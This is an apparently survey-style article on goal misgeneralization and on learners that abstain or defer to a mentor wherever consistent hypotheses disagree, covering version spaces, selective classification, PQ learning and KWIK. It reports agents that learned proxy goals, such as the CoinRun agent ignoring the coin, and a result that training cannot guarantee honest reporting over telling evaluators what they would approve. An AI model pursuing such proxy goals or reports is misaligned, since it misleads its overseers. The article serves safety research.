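# Acting only where consistent hypotheses agree: disagreement regions, KWIK learning and deferral under goal ambiguity

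## The problem: training data that fit more than one goal

A machine-learning system learns a rule from examples, and a finite set of examples nearly always fits more than one rule. This is often harmless because the rules that fit the examples also agree on later inputs. Disagreement between them matters most when the rule is a goal, meaning a specification of which outcomes the system should bring about. A system that has learned the wrong goal can appear to work correctly as long as its surroundings resemble the training data, and then competently pursue an outcome nobody intended once they change.

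One remedy is for the learner to keep every rule that fits the examples, act where those rules all agree, and hand the remaining cases to a person. The basic idea dates from learning theory of the 1970s, and AI safety researchers took it up in the 2010s. The failure this remedy should prevent is easiest to see in a video game.

### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a two-dimensional game in which the player starts at the left of a level and tries to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward. Touching the coin earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode, and nothing else earned a reward. The agents trained on 100,000 different computer-generated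 levels, so they could not rely on a memorised sequence of moves, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

After training, the researchers moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still coped with the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and got the same result. They also made the coin invisible, and the agent's score stayed almost the same. The agent collected coins only when it happened to run into them.

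The reward function was correct, but "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" earned the same reward on every training level. The result was goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The unintended goal is called a proxy goal. An agent that gets stuck or flails in a new situation has a different and usually milder problem. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent had learned to follow a partner that visited coloured spheres in the right order. When they swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and scored far lower than it would have by moving randomly.

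It isn't obvious which proxy the CoinRun agent had learned. To test whether it was heading for the end wall or just moving right, Langosco and colleagues built levels where it could pass through the wall. It did so all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates when the agent was at the wall. So at least three goals fitted the training levels, and two parts of the same agent had learned different wrong ones.

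Which goal an agent learns depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some rules over others that fit equally well. The result is hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched the original target in colour but not shape, 89% of the time. In a larger study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. In this study, shape generally mattered more than colour. A single score per object was enough to predict, with about 90% accuracy, which of two objects an agent would reach more often. Goals from an early stage of training also persisted through a later stage with a different target. These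 results allow some prediction for agents much like those already studied, but they provide little basis for trusting a new agent.

More varied training levels help agents learn the intended goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably. Shah and colleagues spread coins over the rightmost 20% of the level during training, and the agent learned to find them anywhere in the level. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) later showed in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that a little variety is not always enough. They call a level "distinguishing" if pursuing the proxy goal can earn the agent less reward under the true goal. In two of their three maze games, standard training kept producing agents that pursued the proxy goal until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing.

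Their explanation is that standard training looks only for a policy whose average reward is within some tolerance ε of the best possible. If total reward on each level ranges from 0 to 1, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others. Its average loss is therefore at most α, the share of training levels that are distinguishing. If α ≤ ε, the policy is within the tolerance.

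In those runs, the training data already contained evidence against the proxy. With reliable labels, a learner that eliminated every goal contradicted by an example could have ruled out the proxy after one level that distinguished the two goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had more success using an adversary that searches for levels where the agent's score falls furthest below the best achievable. But the adversary can only use levels that someone can generate before deployment. They write that if none of those levels distinguishes the two goals, other assumptions may be necessary, and they point to work on agents that ask an expert.

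CoinRun is an old, small case, but it is still the standard one, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the moved coin as its example of goal misgeneralization. The same ambiguity occurs in language models. Anthropic trained one model on documents that attributed a set of cheese preferences to affordability, and another on documents that attributed the same preferences to pro-American values. It then fine-tuned both on the same cheese data, which fit either value, and each model generalized to the value in its own documents.

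### Four hypotheses and two examples

A simplified version of the CoinRun case can be checked by hand. Two yes/no features describe the end of an episode: *c* is 1 if the agent touched the coin, and *w* is 1 if it reached the right-hand wall. Training includes only two kinds of episode. In successful episodes, the agent reached both the coin and the wall and got the reward, so (1,1) → reward. In failed episodes, it reached neither, so (0,0) → no reward.

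A *hypothesis* is a candidate rule from inputs to outputs, here a candidate reward function that takes the pair (*c*, *w*) and returns reward or no reward. The *hypothesis class* is the collection of all the hypotheses that the learner considers before it sees data. Two yes/no features give four possible inputs, and a rule can return either output on each of them, so the largest possible class has 2⁴ = 16 members. The example (1,1) → reward removes the eight functions that withhold the reward there. The example (0,0) → no reward removes half of the rest. Four functions survive:

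| Episode (*c*, *w*) | Training label | *c* | *w* | *c* AND *w* | *c* OR *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) coin and wall | reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,0) neither | no reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) coin only | none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0,1) wall only | none | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

These four make up the *consistent set*, the hypotheses in the class that fit all the training data. Learning theorists call it the version space, a term that El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, credit to a 1977 paper by Mitchell. The *disagreement region* is the set of inputs on which at least two consistent hypotheses give different outputs, and the remaining inputs form the agreement region. Here the disagreement region consists of (1,0), the coin without the wall, and (0,1), the wall without the coin. Moving the coin makes these episodes possible.

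To *abstain* is to give no answer, written ⊥ in the literature and read as "I don't know". To *defer* is to abstain and hand the decision to a *mentor*, the person or trusted system that answers questions or takes over. *Coverage* is the share of inputs on which the learner answers instead of abstaining. In the example, coverage is 100% on the training levels. If somebody then moves the coins and 30% of episodes end as (1,0) or (0,1), coverage drops to 70%, even though the learner hasn't changed.

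Answers from the mentor shrink the consistent set. Suppose the learner asks about (1,0) and the mentor answers "reward". That rules out both *w* and *c* AND *w*. The remaining hypotheses, *c* and *c* OR *w*, still disagree on (0,1). If the learner asks about (0,1) and the mentor answers "no reward", only *c* remains, and the learner no longer needs to ask.

The argument for trusting the agreement region assumes that the problem is *realizable*, meaning that the true hypothesis lies in the hypothesis class. If it does, and the labels are correct, the true hypothesis always stays in the consistent set, so wherever all the consistent hypotheses agree, they agree with the truth. Without realizability, they can all agree on a wrong answer. Suppose a designer supplied a class containing only *w* and *c* AND *w*. Both fit the two training examples, and both return "no reward" on (1,0). The learner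 would then wrongly predict, without deferring, that touching the coin away from the wall earns no reward.

If a builder makes the class as large as possible, the learner can't generalize. In the table, when all 16 functions are allowed, the agreement region contains only the two training inputs. The same is true whenever the class contains every function, because for any unseen input, two of the functions fit the data equally well and differ only on that input. Adding a third feature, such as whether the agent was still moving right when the episode ended, would raise the number of functions to 256, and the same two training episodes would leave 64 of them consistent with the data. A narrower class gives more coverage but is more likely to leave out the true function.

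Real goals seldom come as short lists of Boolean functions, but the same picture holds for continuous ones. Shah and colleagues describe an assistant that learns to book flights from a user's past choices, by finding weights θ for cost, number of stops and night flying. Two past choices boil down to three inequalities:

- 3θ_cost ≥ θ_stops
- θ_night ≥ θ_cost + θ_stops
- θ_cost + θ_night ≥ θ_stops

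The user's true weights, (−1, −5, −3), satisfy all three. So do the weights (1, −5, 2), which describe somebody who likes expensive flights at night. An assistant with those weights would reproduce every past choice but pick the worst flight on the list for the next booking. The consistent set is a whole region of weight space, and a learner that kept all of it would ask the user about that booking because the two weightings disagree on it.

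### The proposal and where it came from

Shah and colleagues briefly describe this proposal as one of several possible ways to prevent goal misgeneralization. The learner would represent all the functions that do well on the training data and defer to humans where those functions disagree. They worry that this may take too much computation, and that a learner that acts only when all the functions agree may be too conservative to be useful. They also worry that a learner that instead averages the functions, weighted by their probability, may depend heavily on the probabilities it started with.

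The proposal also needs a mentor who can tell the right answer once the question comes up. This is trivial in CoinRun but may not be for the goals that most worry safety researchers. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers systems that answer questions about things their developers cannot observe. The training data then fit both the goal of reporting what you believe and the goal of reporting what the evaluators would mark as true. The paper proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest system, even if all the feedback in training is correct. For a well-informed system, the two goals give different answers where the evaluators would be mistaken. If the system deferred to the same evaluators there, they would give the wrong label, which would eliminate the honest hypothesis.

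The idea entered AI safety under the name "inductive ambiguity identification", a term from a 2014 agenda by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 paper by Taylor, Yudkowsky and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, lists it first among eight research topics. The paper illustrates the problem with a well-known parable about an army neural network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network learned to distinguish the pictures by brightness. Taylor and colleagues wanted a classifier that could detect that its training set had no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask the user about such cases, but only when necessary.

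They wanted guarantees that after a certain period a system makes no significant mistakes at all, and they dismissed methods that are right 95% of the time, since a single error could be very harmful. The closest existing match they found was KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which the learner abstains when plausible hypotheses differ but may do so only a limited number of times.

Jessica Taylor gave a milder example in a 2016 talk, published in February 2017 as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. A classifier is trained to recognise cats, but it sees only house cats and dogs. People know from long experience that wild cats are cats, but the training images may not settle the question, so the classifier should report that a wild cat is an ambiguous case. Taylor acknowledged that realizability, the assumption that one of the learner's hypotheses is true, describes the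 real world poorly, because the world is far too large to be one of those hypotheses.

Turning the proposal into a working system takes a series of steps, roughly in this order:

1. Choose a hypothesis class, and find a way to test whether the consistent hypotheses agree on a new input.
2. Put a limit on the number of questions that the learner will need to ask.
3. Separate disagreement between hypotheses from label noise, the randomness in the labels that would remain even for someone who knew the true hypothesis.
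4. Decide how much agreement to require before the system acts.
5. Approximate the consistent set with neural networks, whose possible settings are far too many to list.
6. Where the hypotheses are reward functions, decide which differences between them matter for the choice of action.
7. Extend the procedure to sequences of actions, in which one early mistake may be impossible to undo.
8. Test the whole system, mentor included, before deployment.

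## Finding the inputs on which all consistent hypotheses agree

A small table is enough to show where the four reward functions in the coin example disagree. Most hypothesis classes are too large to write out, and many are infinite. But a learner that acts only where all consistent hypotheses agree doesn't need the full list. It only has to check, for each new input, whether any two consistent hypotheses label it differently, and it can do this with the fitting procedure used in training.

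El-Yaniv and Wiener call the resulting rule the *consistent selective strategy*. The learner picks any hypothesis that fits all the training data, answers with it wherever every other consistent hypothesis gives the same label, and abstains everywhere else. Any consistent hypothesis will do, because the learner answers only where they all agree.

### Fitting the data twice

Suppose that the labels are 0 and 1 and a new input *x* arrives. The test has three steps:

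1. Add (*x*, 1) to the training data and look for a hypothesis in the class that fits everything.
2. Add (*x*, 0) instead, and look again.
3. If both searches succeed, abstain. If only one succeeds, answer with the label that worked.

If both searches succeed, they return two hypotheses that fit the original data and disagree on *x*, so *x* lies in the disagreement region. Conversely, if two consistent hypotheses disagree on *x*, each makes one of the searches succeed, so the test is exact. In the coin example, both searches succeed on the input (1,0), because "touched the coin" fits the data with the label "reward" and "reached the wall" fits it with the label "no reward". If neither search succeeds, no hypothesis in the class fits the training data, so something is wrong with the class or the labels.

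The test requires two fits per input, and it is reliable only if the search finds a fit whenever one exists. Linear classifiers divide the inputs with a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent, so each fit means checking whether such a boundary can separate two sets of points, which fast algorithms can do exactly. Neural networks are harder, because a training run that fails to find a fit doesn't prove that there is none.

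The same test can improve other abstention rules. A common rule for linear classifiers is to abstain on inputs close to the decision boundary. El-Yaniv and Wiener modified this rule to predict wherever all consistent classifiers agreed, since no error was possible there, and this improved the trade-off between errors and coverage.

### Earlier versions of the rule

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, wanted a learning algorithm that produces a program whose possible outputs are "Yes", "No" and "I don't know". They called the algorithm reliable if the program never outputs a wrong "Yes" or "No". A program that always outputs "I don't know" meets that standard, so they also required that, with high probability, the program output "I don't know" on at most a small share of inputs.

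Their method relies on a teacher who breaks a complicated concept into simple ones. In one example, the teacher builds a simplified tax-law definition of a dependent from pieces such as "my child or my parent" and "under 19 or in college". For each piece, the learner keeps a list of every simple formula that fits the examples. It trusts the value of a piece only when all the formulas on that list agree, and it learns later pieces only from examples on which the formulas within each earlier list agree. The lists stay manageable because each formula combines just two quantities.

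Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, used the disagreement region to choose which examples to have labelled. Labelling an input inside the region always eliminates at least one consistent hypothesis, while labelling one outside it adds nothing because every consistent hypothesis already predicts that label. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2012), in *Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification*, later formally connected this use of the region to abstention by showing that when the abstention rate falls quickly with more data, a learner that asks for labels only in the disagreement region needs few of them.

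Cohn and colleagues also explained why training one neural network and treating its middling outputs, say between 0.1 and 0.9, as the uncertain region can miss part of that region. In their illustration, the positive inputs formed two separate areas, and the first random sample contained no positive example from the second. The network labelled that whole area negative with high confidence, and after ten rounds of selecting queries by this method, none had come from there. A single network's output reflects how near an input is to that network's own boundary, but other networks that fit the data equally well may draw the boundary elsewhere.

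### Why the strategy never errs

In a realizable problem with correct labels, the strategy makes no errors, because the true hypothesis is always among those that have to agree.

Most guarantees in learning theory hold with high probability over the choice of training data. This one is certain, however small the sample.

El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that no rule with the same guarantee can have greater coverage. Suppose a rule answers on some input *x*₀ where two consistent hypotheses disagree. Its answer contradicts at least one of them, say *h*. Since *h* fits all the training examples, the learner would have seen the same data if *h* had been true, and the rule would have given the same answer and been wrong. A rule that never errs, whichever hypothesis is true, must therefore abstain on *x*₀.

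This becomes a statement about error rates if inputs are drawn from a distribution that gives *x*₀ a small probability ε and divides the rest equally among the training inputs. There is then some chance of drawing that same training sample, and when that happens the rival has an error rate of ε.

The argument applies only to rules that must be right for every hypothesis in the class and every distribution of inputs. A rule can answer more often if it relies on some hypotheses being more probable than others, or if its users accept occasional errors.

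### Two coverage examples

Coverage depends heavily on the hypothesis class. In a favourable case, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the true label is 1 at or above some unknown threshold and 0 below it. After *n* examples, every threshold between the largest input labelled 0 and the smallest input labelled 1 is still possible, so the disagreement region is the gap between those two inputs.

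A symmetry argument bounds the expected length of the gap. Suppose we draw *n* + 1 inputs uniformly and set one aside at random. It lies in the disagreement region of the other *n* only if it is the nearest input below the true threshold or the nearest one above it. At most two of the *n* + 1 inputs qualify, so the chance is at most 2/(*n* + 1). Because the input set aside is uniform and independent of the others, this chance equals the expected length of the gap. With 99 examples, the learner abstains on about 2% of new inputs on average.

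*Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (Hanneke, 2015) generalizes this argument using the *version space compression set*, the smallest set of training examples that rules out the same hypotheses as the whole sample. For the threshold, this set is the two examples that bound the gap. In general, the expected probability of the disagreement region after *n* examples is at most the expected size of the compression set for *n* + 1 examples, divided by *n* + 1.

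An average can hide unlucky samples. A theorem in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (2020) implies that if the compression set never has more than *k* members, then with probability at least 1 − δ the disagreement region has probability at most

2/(*n* − 2*k*) × (*k* ln 4 + ln(1/δ)).

For the threshold with 99 examples and 95% confidence, this comes to about 12%. A direct calculation gives about 4.7%, so the general theorem's figure is within a factor of three of the direct one.

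The unfavourable case is a class of hypotheses that each label at most one input positive. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely inputs and all the examples so far are negative. It is still possible that no input is positive, or that any one of the unseen inputs is, so the learner must abstain on every input it hasn't seen. After 99 random examples, it still abstains on about 91% of new inputs, and it needs about 3,900 examples to reduce that to 2%. If the inputs were points on a continuous line instead, the learner would practically never see the same one twice, and coverage would stay at zero.

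### How coverage grows with more data

For any finite class of *H* hypotheses, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, coverage after *n* examples is at least

1 − (*H* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *n*.

If there are fewer possible inputs than hypotheses, the number of inputs replaces *H* in the abstention bound. The corresponding error bound for an ordinary learner, which picks one consistent hypothesis and always answers, has ln *H* in place of *H* ln 2. With 1,000 hypotheses and 95% confidence, about 200 examples are enough to keep the ordinary learner's error rate below 5%, but the abstention bound guarantees an abstention rate below 5% only after almost 14,000.

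The gap comes from the number of cases each proof has to rule out. The ordinary learner fails only if a bad hypothesis survives the data, and there are at most *H* of those. The abstaining learner has low coverage if the surviving hypotheses disagree with one another on many inputs, and there are 2^*H* possible groups of survivors. El-Yaniv and Wiener use a class with exactly one positive input to show that no general bound can improve on theirs by more than a constant factor.

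Infinite classes can be worse still. Their example for linear classifiers places the positives and negatives on two separate arcs that bulge towards each other. For any unseen point, some straight line misclassifies it while classifying every seen point correctly. Coverage is therefore zero after any finite number of examples, even though an ordinary linear classifier would soon make few errors. But when the inputs come from a fixed number of Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters, the abstention rate for linear classifiers falls in proportion to 1/*n*, apart from logarithmic factors that grow quickly with the number of dimensions.

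### The disagreement coefficient and the star number

Learning theorists use two numbers to distinguish the good cases from the bad ones. One is the *disagreement coefficient*, which is defined for a particular true hypothesis and distribution of inputs. For each *r*, the disagreement region is the set of inputs on which at least two hypotheses disagree, counting only hypotheses that differ from the truth on at most a share *r* of inputs. The coefficient is the largest ratio of this region's probability to *r* as *r* varies above a chosen minimum, or 1 if the ratio never gets that high.

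For the threshold, hypotheses within *r* of the truth can place the boundary up to *r* to either side of the true one. Together they disagree on an interval of length 2*r*, so the coefficient is 2. In the class with at most one positive among 1,000 inputs, suppose the true hypothesis labels no input positive. Every other hypothesis is wrong about only one input, but together they disagree on all 1,000, so the coefficient is 1,000.

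The disagreement coefficient turns a bound on error into a bound on abstention. After *n* examples, standard theory gives an error rate *r* that, with high probability, no consistent hypothesis exceeds. The disagreement region, where the learner abstains, then has probability at most *r* times the coefficient. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (2017) proves conversely that an abstention rate that falls about as fast as 1/*n* implies a bound on the coefficient.

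A designer usually can't calculate the coefficient in advance, since it depends on the true hypothesis. The *star number*, which Hanneke and Yang introduced in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014), depends only on the class. It is the largest number *s* for which there are *s* inputs and a central hypothesis such that, for each input, another hypothesis differs from the central one on that input and agrees with it on the rest. If there is no largest number, the star number is infinite.

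| Class and setting | Disagreement coefficient | Star number | Expected abstention after 99 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, uniform inputs on [0,1] | 2 | 2 | about 2% |
| At most one positive among 1,000 equally likely inputs; in truth, none | 1,000 | 1,000 | about 91% |
| Linear classifiers in two or more dimensions | depends on the truth and the inputs | infinite | up to 100% |

The star number governs worst-case coverage. Hanneke and Yang proved that the compression set never has more than *s* members, so the expected abstention rate after *n* examples is at most *s*/(*n* + 1) for any distribution. For a lower bound on abstention, suppose the central hypothesis is true and the inputs are spread evenly over the *s* special ones. Each special input stays in dispute until the learner sees it, because one hypothesis differs from the truth only there. If *s* is infinite, an unfavourable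 distribution can keep coverage close to zero for any given sample size. Hanneke notes that the star number is also the largest value of the disagreement coefficient over all distributions and true hypotheses.

A class of goals can therefore prevent generalization even if it doesn't contain every possible function. Suppose a designer worries that the intended goal might contain an exception, and so, for every possible situation, adds to the class a version of the goal that differs only in that situation. The star number is then at least as large as the number of situations, and the learner has to abstain in every situation it hasn't seen.

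### When deployment inputs differ from training inputs

The coverage results so far assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. In goal misgeneralization they come from a different one, which affects the two parts of the theory differently.

The guarantee against errors holds in full for inputs from a new environment, and even for inputs that an adversary picks, because its proof doesn't depend on the input distribution. It does require the true hypothesis to stay the same. If the correct label for a given input changes between training and deployment, the old examples may have eliminated the hypothesis that is now true.

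The coverage guarantee no longer holds when the deployment distribution differs from the training distribution. The threshold learner with 99 examples has a disputed gap about 0.02 wide, and if every deployment input falls inside it, the learner answers none of them. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) shows that the abstention rate on the deployment distribution is at most the abstention rate on the training distribution plus the total variation distance between the two, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of inputs. The coin example with 30% new kinds of episode reaches this limit if the proportions of the other episodes stay the same, since the distance and the abstention rate are then both 0.3.

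They also give a bound that is more useful when only some inputs are new. Among deployment inputs at most Λ times as common as in training, the learner abstains at no more than Λ times its training rate. It therefore still acts on most familiar inputs, and its extra questions concern inputs that were rare or absent in training.

### Accepting a few errors in exchange for coverage

A learner that must never make an error can need an exponential number of examples even when the input distribution doesn't change. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 1990 result by Kivinen that this happens under Rivest and Sloan's standard even for learning rectangles from uniformly distributed inputs. They set a weaker goal, PQ learning, which requires that with high probability the abstention rate on *P* and the error rate on *Q* add up to at most ε. To achieve this, the learner gets a batch of unlabeled deployment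 inputs in advance.

An example with intervals shows why the unlabelled inputs help. Suppose the true positives form an interval on a line, and all *n* training examples are negative. A short enough interval around any new input is consistent with the training data, so the consistent selective strategy would abstain on every new input. But the true interval must fit inside a single gap between neighbouring training inputs. The learner can therefore abstain in any gap that holds more than *k* of the *n* unlabelled deployment inputs and answer "negative" everywhere else. If the true interval lies in a gap where the learner answers, the learner makes at most *k* errors.

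This also suggests how often the learner abstains and errs. Fewer than *n*/*k* gaps can hold more than *k* of the deployment inputs, and each gap has a probability of roughly 1/*n* under the training distribution. The learner therefore abstains on about 1/*k* of ordinary inputs and errs on at most *k*/*n* of the deployment batch. Setting *k* to about √*n* makes both shares about 1/√*n*.

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, does this for general classes:

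1. Train an ordinary classifier *h* on the labelled data.
2. Search for another hypothesis in the class that agrees with *h* on every training input but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the deployment inputs, counting only those not yet rejected.
3. Reject all inputs on which the two disagree, and search again. Stop when the search finds nothing.

Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. The search is an ordinary training run on a data set that contains many copies of each training input with *h*'s label and one copy of each remaining deployment input with the opposite of *h*'s label.

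The argument that it works is similar to the proof for the consistent selective strategy. The true hypothesis is one of the candidates in the search, so if *h* were wrong on more than ε of the remaining deployment inputs, the true hypothesis would disagree with it there and the search wouldn't have stopped. Unlike strict unanimity, the rule ignores disagreements that affect only a few deployment inputs.

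The theorem gives an abstention rate on *P* of at most ε* and an error rate on *Q* of at most 2ε*, with probability at least 1 − δ, where

ε* = √(8*d* ln(2*n*) / *n*) + 8 ln(16/δ) / *n*.

Here *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible combination. For intervals, *d* is 2, and reducing ε* to 5% with 95% confidence takes nearly 80,000 labelled training inputs and as many unlabelled deployment inputs. Even then, the guarantee permits errors on 10% of deployment inputs. A lower bound shows that for some classes no method can beat a rate of √(*d*/*n*) by more than a constant factor. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) points out that the unlabelled inputs are provably necessary.

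The error rate in this theorem is a share of all deployment inputs, including those the learner rejects. If the learner rejects 90% of all inputs and errs on 5% of all inputs, half of its answers are wrong. This falls far short of the standard that Taylor and colleagues set for AI systems in which a single error could be very harmful. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that if the training data underrepresent some group of people, the learner will also abstain unevenly across groups, and that it may be better to collect more varied data.

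In one of their experiments on handwritten letters, the training set had only lower-case letters and the test set also included capitals. In another, an adversary found test letters that the trained classifier got wrong and repeated them many times. A variant of the algorithm that needs no training labels achieved high accuracy while mostly rejecting capitals or the adversary's letters. A rejection rule chosen without using the test inputs can't defend against the repetition, because the adversary can fill the test set with copies of a single mistake. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) continues this work, with separate limits on the error rate and the rejection rate.

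### Ordinary and adversarial inputs in one stream

Waiting for a batch of deployment inputs is often impractical. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) study inputs that arrive one at a time in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*. Each input either comes from a fixed distribution or is chosen freely by an adversary. The learner answers or abstains, then receives the correct label, but is not told which inputs the adversary chose.

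The learner's score is the number of wrong answers on any input plus the number of abstentions on ordinary inputs. Abstentions on the adversary's inputs don't count. This seems reasonable for a system that should refer unusual cases to people but handle routine ones itself.

Without the option to abstain, an adversary can force unlimited mistakes even on the simple threshold class, by always choosing an input inside the remaining gap. With it, Goel and colleagues prove the following bounds over *T* rounds:

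- If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, the total is on the order of *d*² log *T*.
- If it doesn't, and the class has VC dimension 1, the total is on the order of √(*T* log *T*).
- For rectangles in *d* dimensions whose sides are parallel to the axes, also without knowledge of the distribution, the total is on the order of *d*√(*T* log *T*).

None of these bounds depends on how many inputs the adversary inserts. Ignoring constants, the first bound is about 14 and the second about 3,700 for a million rounds and a VC dimension of 1, so knowing what ordinary inputs look like allows a much smaller bound.

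The learner for a known distribution considers both the disagreement region and the probability that several random inputs are jointly undetermined, meaning that the consistent hypotheses can label them in every possible combination. The disagreement region is the single-input case. The learner abstains where uncertainty is high, but answers where a wrong answer would eliminate much of the remaining uncertainty, because it can tolerate the few mistakes that teach it the most. This makes sense when errors do little harm and correct labels follow promptly, but less so when one wrong action could do lasting damage.

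### Recent methods that give up exactness

The set of consistent hypotheses can't be searched exactly for large vision and language models, and much recent work ranks inputs by how likely the model is to be wrong. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) does this using the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best way to choose between two explanations of an observation. The ideal score for an input is the ratio of its probability among inputs the model gets right to its probability among inputs it gets wrong. The paper shows that several existing scores approximate this ratio, and it proposes two new scores and a way to combine scores. These new methods did better than earlier scores on image and text benchmarks where the inputs shifted but the set of labels stayed the same. Because the scores depend on estimates, they improve the trade-off between errors and coverage but don't guarantee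 zero errors.

*STAND* (Weitekamp, Smith and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICML 2026) stays closer to the original idea. The method is for programs that a person teaches interactively by marking each proposed action as right or wrong. The program has to learn the "if" part of its if–then rules from a few dozen examples, and many rules usually fit so few examples.

STAND builds on decision trees, which classify an input through a series of simple tests. The usual algorithm picks the test that best separates the positive examples from the negative ones, splits the data, and repeats, breaking ties at random. STAND keeps every test that scores within about 10% of the best. The number of trees could then grow exponentially, but when different tests select the same training examples, the rest of the tree is the same, so STAND stores it only once. Collecting all the good trees often takes only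 slightly longer than building one.

STAND calculates a certainty score for each new input. The score falls when the stored trees disagree about the input or when the input lacks features that all the relevant training examples shared, so it can be low even when all the trees predict the same label. *AI2T* (2024), a system that lets people build tutoring software by teaching an agent, uses STAND's certainty scores. Labeling a low-certainty example tends to improve the agent considerably because the label eliminates many bad rules.

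On a deliberately difficult artificial task with 400 features and 100 examples, STAND reached 92.8% accuracy, compared with 88.6% for a single decision tree and 84.8% for XGBoost, which combines many trees. An older method that maintains version spaces reached 55.5%, and Weitekamp and colleagues attribute its low accuracy to the large number of features. On three more realistic tasks, a dice game and two kinds of arithmetic tutoring, STAND's accuracy was above 99.4% after 25 examples.

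The certainty scores were also largely accurate. When STAND was fully certain that an action was right, the action was right 99.71% of the time. An exact consistent selective strategy would have made no errors in a realizable problem. One likely reason for STAND's errors is that it stores only trees that a step-by-step search would build, and the true rule may not be among them. In return, STAND still works when a teacher gives a few wrong labels, which can leave an exact method with no consistent hypotheses.

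## Learning by asking only when unsure: the KWIK protocol

The consistent selective strategy never errs in a realizable problem, but its coverage guarantee fails when deployment inputs stop resembling training inputs. If a designer expects the world to change, a more useful guarantee would limit the total number of questions the learner asks, whatever inputs arrive. The definition of KWIK learning requires such a limit. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) designed KWIK in *Knows What It Knows* with reinforcement learning in mind, where an agent's own choices affect which inputs it sees next, so the inputs don't follow a fixed distribution.

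### The rules

The learner knows the hypothesis class, an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. An adversary picks the true hypothesis *h*\* from the class, and then every round goes as follows:

1. The adversary picks any input *x*.
2. The learner gives an output or says ⊥.
3. If it gives an output, that output must be within ε of *h*\*(*x*). One output outside this range makes the whole run a failure.
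4. If it says ⊥, it observes the true output, or a noisy version of it in some variants.

The probability of a failed run must be at most δ, and the number of ⊥ answers must never exceed the KWIK bound, *B*(ε, δ). Ideally this bound is at most polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe the class. With exact yes/no labels, "within ε" means "correct", and the algorithms below never fail. The learner gets feedback only after ⊥, so it can't count on finding out later that an answer was wrong.

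The bound limits how many times the learner can say ⊥, but not when. A learner could go through a billion training levels without saying ⊥, then say it as many times as the bound allows on the first day of deployment.

Li and colleagues compare KWIK with two older models of learning. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the learner trains on a labelled sample and must then be accurate on new inputs from the same distribution. In mistake-bound learning, it must answer every time and may make only a limited number of mistakes.

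| Model | Source of the inputs | When the learner sees a label | What the theory limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC | a fixed distribution | during training | the error rate after training |
| Mistake-bound | an adversary | after each mistake | the total number of mistakes |
| KWIK | an adversary | after each ⊥ | the total number of ⊥ answers, with no wrong answers |

KWIK learning is more demanding than mistake-bound or PAC learning. A KWIK learner becomes a mistake-bound learner with the same bound if it guesses whenever it would have said ⊥, because each guess adds at most one mistake. A mistake-bound learner can be converted into a PAC learner. In general, neither conversion works in reverse.

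### A route that more experience never corrects

Li and colleagues motivate the protocol with a route-finding problem. An agent travels repeatedly from a start to a finish and can take any of three paths. Each edge of a path has three known yes/no features, and the cost of crossing it is a weighted sum of them. The true weights are [1, 2, 0], which the agent has to work out from the costs of the edges it crosses. Every path includes four edges with features [1,1,1], so only the remaining edges matter:

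| Path | Remaining edges | True cost | Cost if the weights were [1,1,1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | [0,0,1] and [0,0,1] | 12 | 14 |
| Middle | [1,0,0] | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | [0,1,1] and [0,0,0] | 14 | 14 |

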